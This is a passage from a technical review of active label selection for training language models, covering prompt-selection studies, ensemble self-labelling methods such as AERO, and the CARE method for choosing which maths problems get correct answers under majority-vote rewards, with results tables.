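where C depends on the model and the length of the responses. A prompt with low variance can therefore change the policy only a little. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times lower. The bound doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high variance produces a large or useful change.

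Guo and colleagues trained two language models both on the half of the prompts with the highest scores and, separately, on a random half, using two datasets. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model, and corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Win rates were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher with the highest-scoring half than with the random half.

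Their most striking result is that the top 10% of prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. They didn't report results for a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of this result comes from the selection. They also describe the labels as human, although UltraFeedback contains AI feedback. The saving also excludes the labels used to train the reward model that scored the prompts, which a developer without such a model would have to pay for first.

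The best prompts may also depend on the language model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each copy on three sets of comparisons. The same set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. A company that buys a carefully selected dataset may therefore find that it works poorly for its own model.

### Letting the model label the rest

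A learner can also keep the prompts it doesn't ask about and label them itself. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to decide which prompts to send to the oracle. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the one it scores highest. If most members agree, the ensemble supplies the label, but if the votes are spread over several responses, the prompt goes to the oracle. The threshold adapts to each batch, so the researchers don't have to fix the share of prompts the oracle labels.

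The ensemble's own labels train only the policy, because training the reward models on them could make the ensemble increasingly confident in its own mistakes. For the same reason, the method asks the oracle about pairs whose reward difference is uncertain, and labels pairs itself only where the ensemble's average prediction is most confident.

It also removes pairs that seem too close to judge. To find them, it averages the entropy of the members' separate predictions, the term that information gain subtracts. In tests, this filter helped only slightly.

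Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, a 2024 method that also explores with an ensemble and mixes in the ensemble's labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with the same length correction, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a win rate of 15.3% using 31,500 oracle labels with AERO, 14.2% using 45,300 with SEA, and 12.9% using 64,000 with online DPO on random pairs. For two Llama models, AERO and SEA reached nearly the same win rates, but AERO used 33% and 40% fewer labels.

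To test the routing, they sent a random selection of prompts to the oracle while keeping its share the same. Win rates averaged over three runs were lower at every number of labels. Random routing wastes oracle labels on easy prompts and also leaves the ensemble to label prompts it can't label reliably, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The ensemble's votes can also split for a harmless reason, for instance if two of the 20 responses are almost identical. The oracle was an error-free reward model, so its labels were always consistent.

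*CoAct* (2026) also combines oracle labels for selected pairs with pairs that the model labels itself. The damage that a model's own wrong labels can do is clearest in mathematics, where each problem has a correct answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the policy answers a problem several times, a program checks each answer against the correct one, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If nobody has supplied the correct answer, the learner can use the policy's most common answer instead.

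In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this works at first and then fails. Training on wrong majority answers makes those answers more common, so the next round of labels is worse. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training remained stable.

They then looked for the problems where knowing the correct answer would help most. Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets 12 five times and 15 three times, and the learner treats 12 as correct. GRPO, the training method they used, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each 12 gets a training signal of +0.77 and each 15 gets −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, each 12 should get −0.77 and each 15 should get +1.29. The distance between the two lists of eight signals is then 5.7, the largest possible. The distance is 2.8 if neither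 answer is correct, because all the signals should then be zero, and 0 if 12 is correct.

The learner can't calculate this distance before it has the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority answers that look reliable, requests correct answers for the unreliable problems with the largest predicted distance, and drops the rest. The average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with correct answers for 20% of the training problems unless stated otherwise, was:

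| Labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random problems | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Problems with the most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Problems with the largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing the problems with the most varied answers, a form of uncertainty sampling, worked about as well as choosing at random. Neither was reliably better than using no correct answers, because the wrong majority answers for the other 80% of problems still spoiled the training. CARE even beat selecting problems by the true distance, which CARE could only estimate. Selection by true distance kept all the remaining majority answers, so much of CARE's advantage must come from discarding bad ones.

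### Design differences behind the results

| Study | What the selection rule favours | What the labels train | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs on which an ensemble disagrees | Reward model, which then trains the policy | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Varied responses, then a large implicit reward margin | Policy, by DPO | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | Pairs with gradients unlike earlier ones | Policy, by DPO | Better |
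| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a large predicted quality gap | Policy and reward model, separately | Better for both |
| Singhal and colleagues | Prompts on which an ensemble's votes are split | Policy and reward model | Better than random routing |
| Wang and colleagues | Problems where the majority answer is probably wrong and harmful | Policy, by GRPO | Better, partly from dropping bad labels |

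The seemingly contradictory results in the second and fourth rows may come from different sources of the gap. Both rules favour pairs with a large gap, but Melikidze and colleagues took the gap from a separate reward model, which can recognise a difference in quality that the policy hasn't learned yet. Oh and colleagues took it from the policy's own implicit rewards, which are all zero at the start. Later in training, a large gap in these rewards often marks a difference that the policy has already learned. Lin and colleagues' results with the same kind of rule fit this explanation, though nobody in these studies tested it by changing only the source of the gap.

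The range of candidates could matter as well. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent responses and some terrible ones, so a rule that selects for contrast has many suitable pairs to choose from. Sixteen responses from one policy are more alike, so a random pair is closer to the best available pair. This would favour selection in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment and random choice in Oh and colleagues', but it doesn't explain the gain at Google DeepMind, where all 16 responses also came from one policy.

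Programs and AI judges supplied the labels in all six studies. As in robotics, human errors could change the ranking of the rules. They would probably favour rules that pick pairs with a large quality gap, because people should find those pairs easier to judge.
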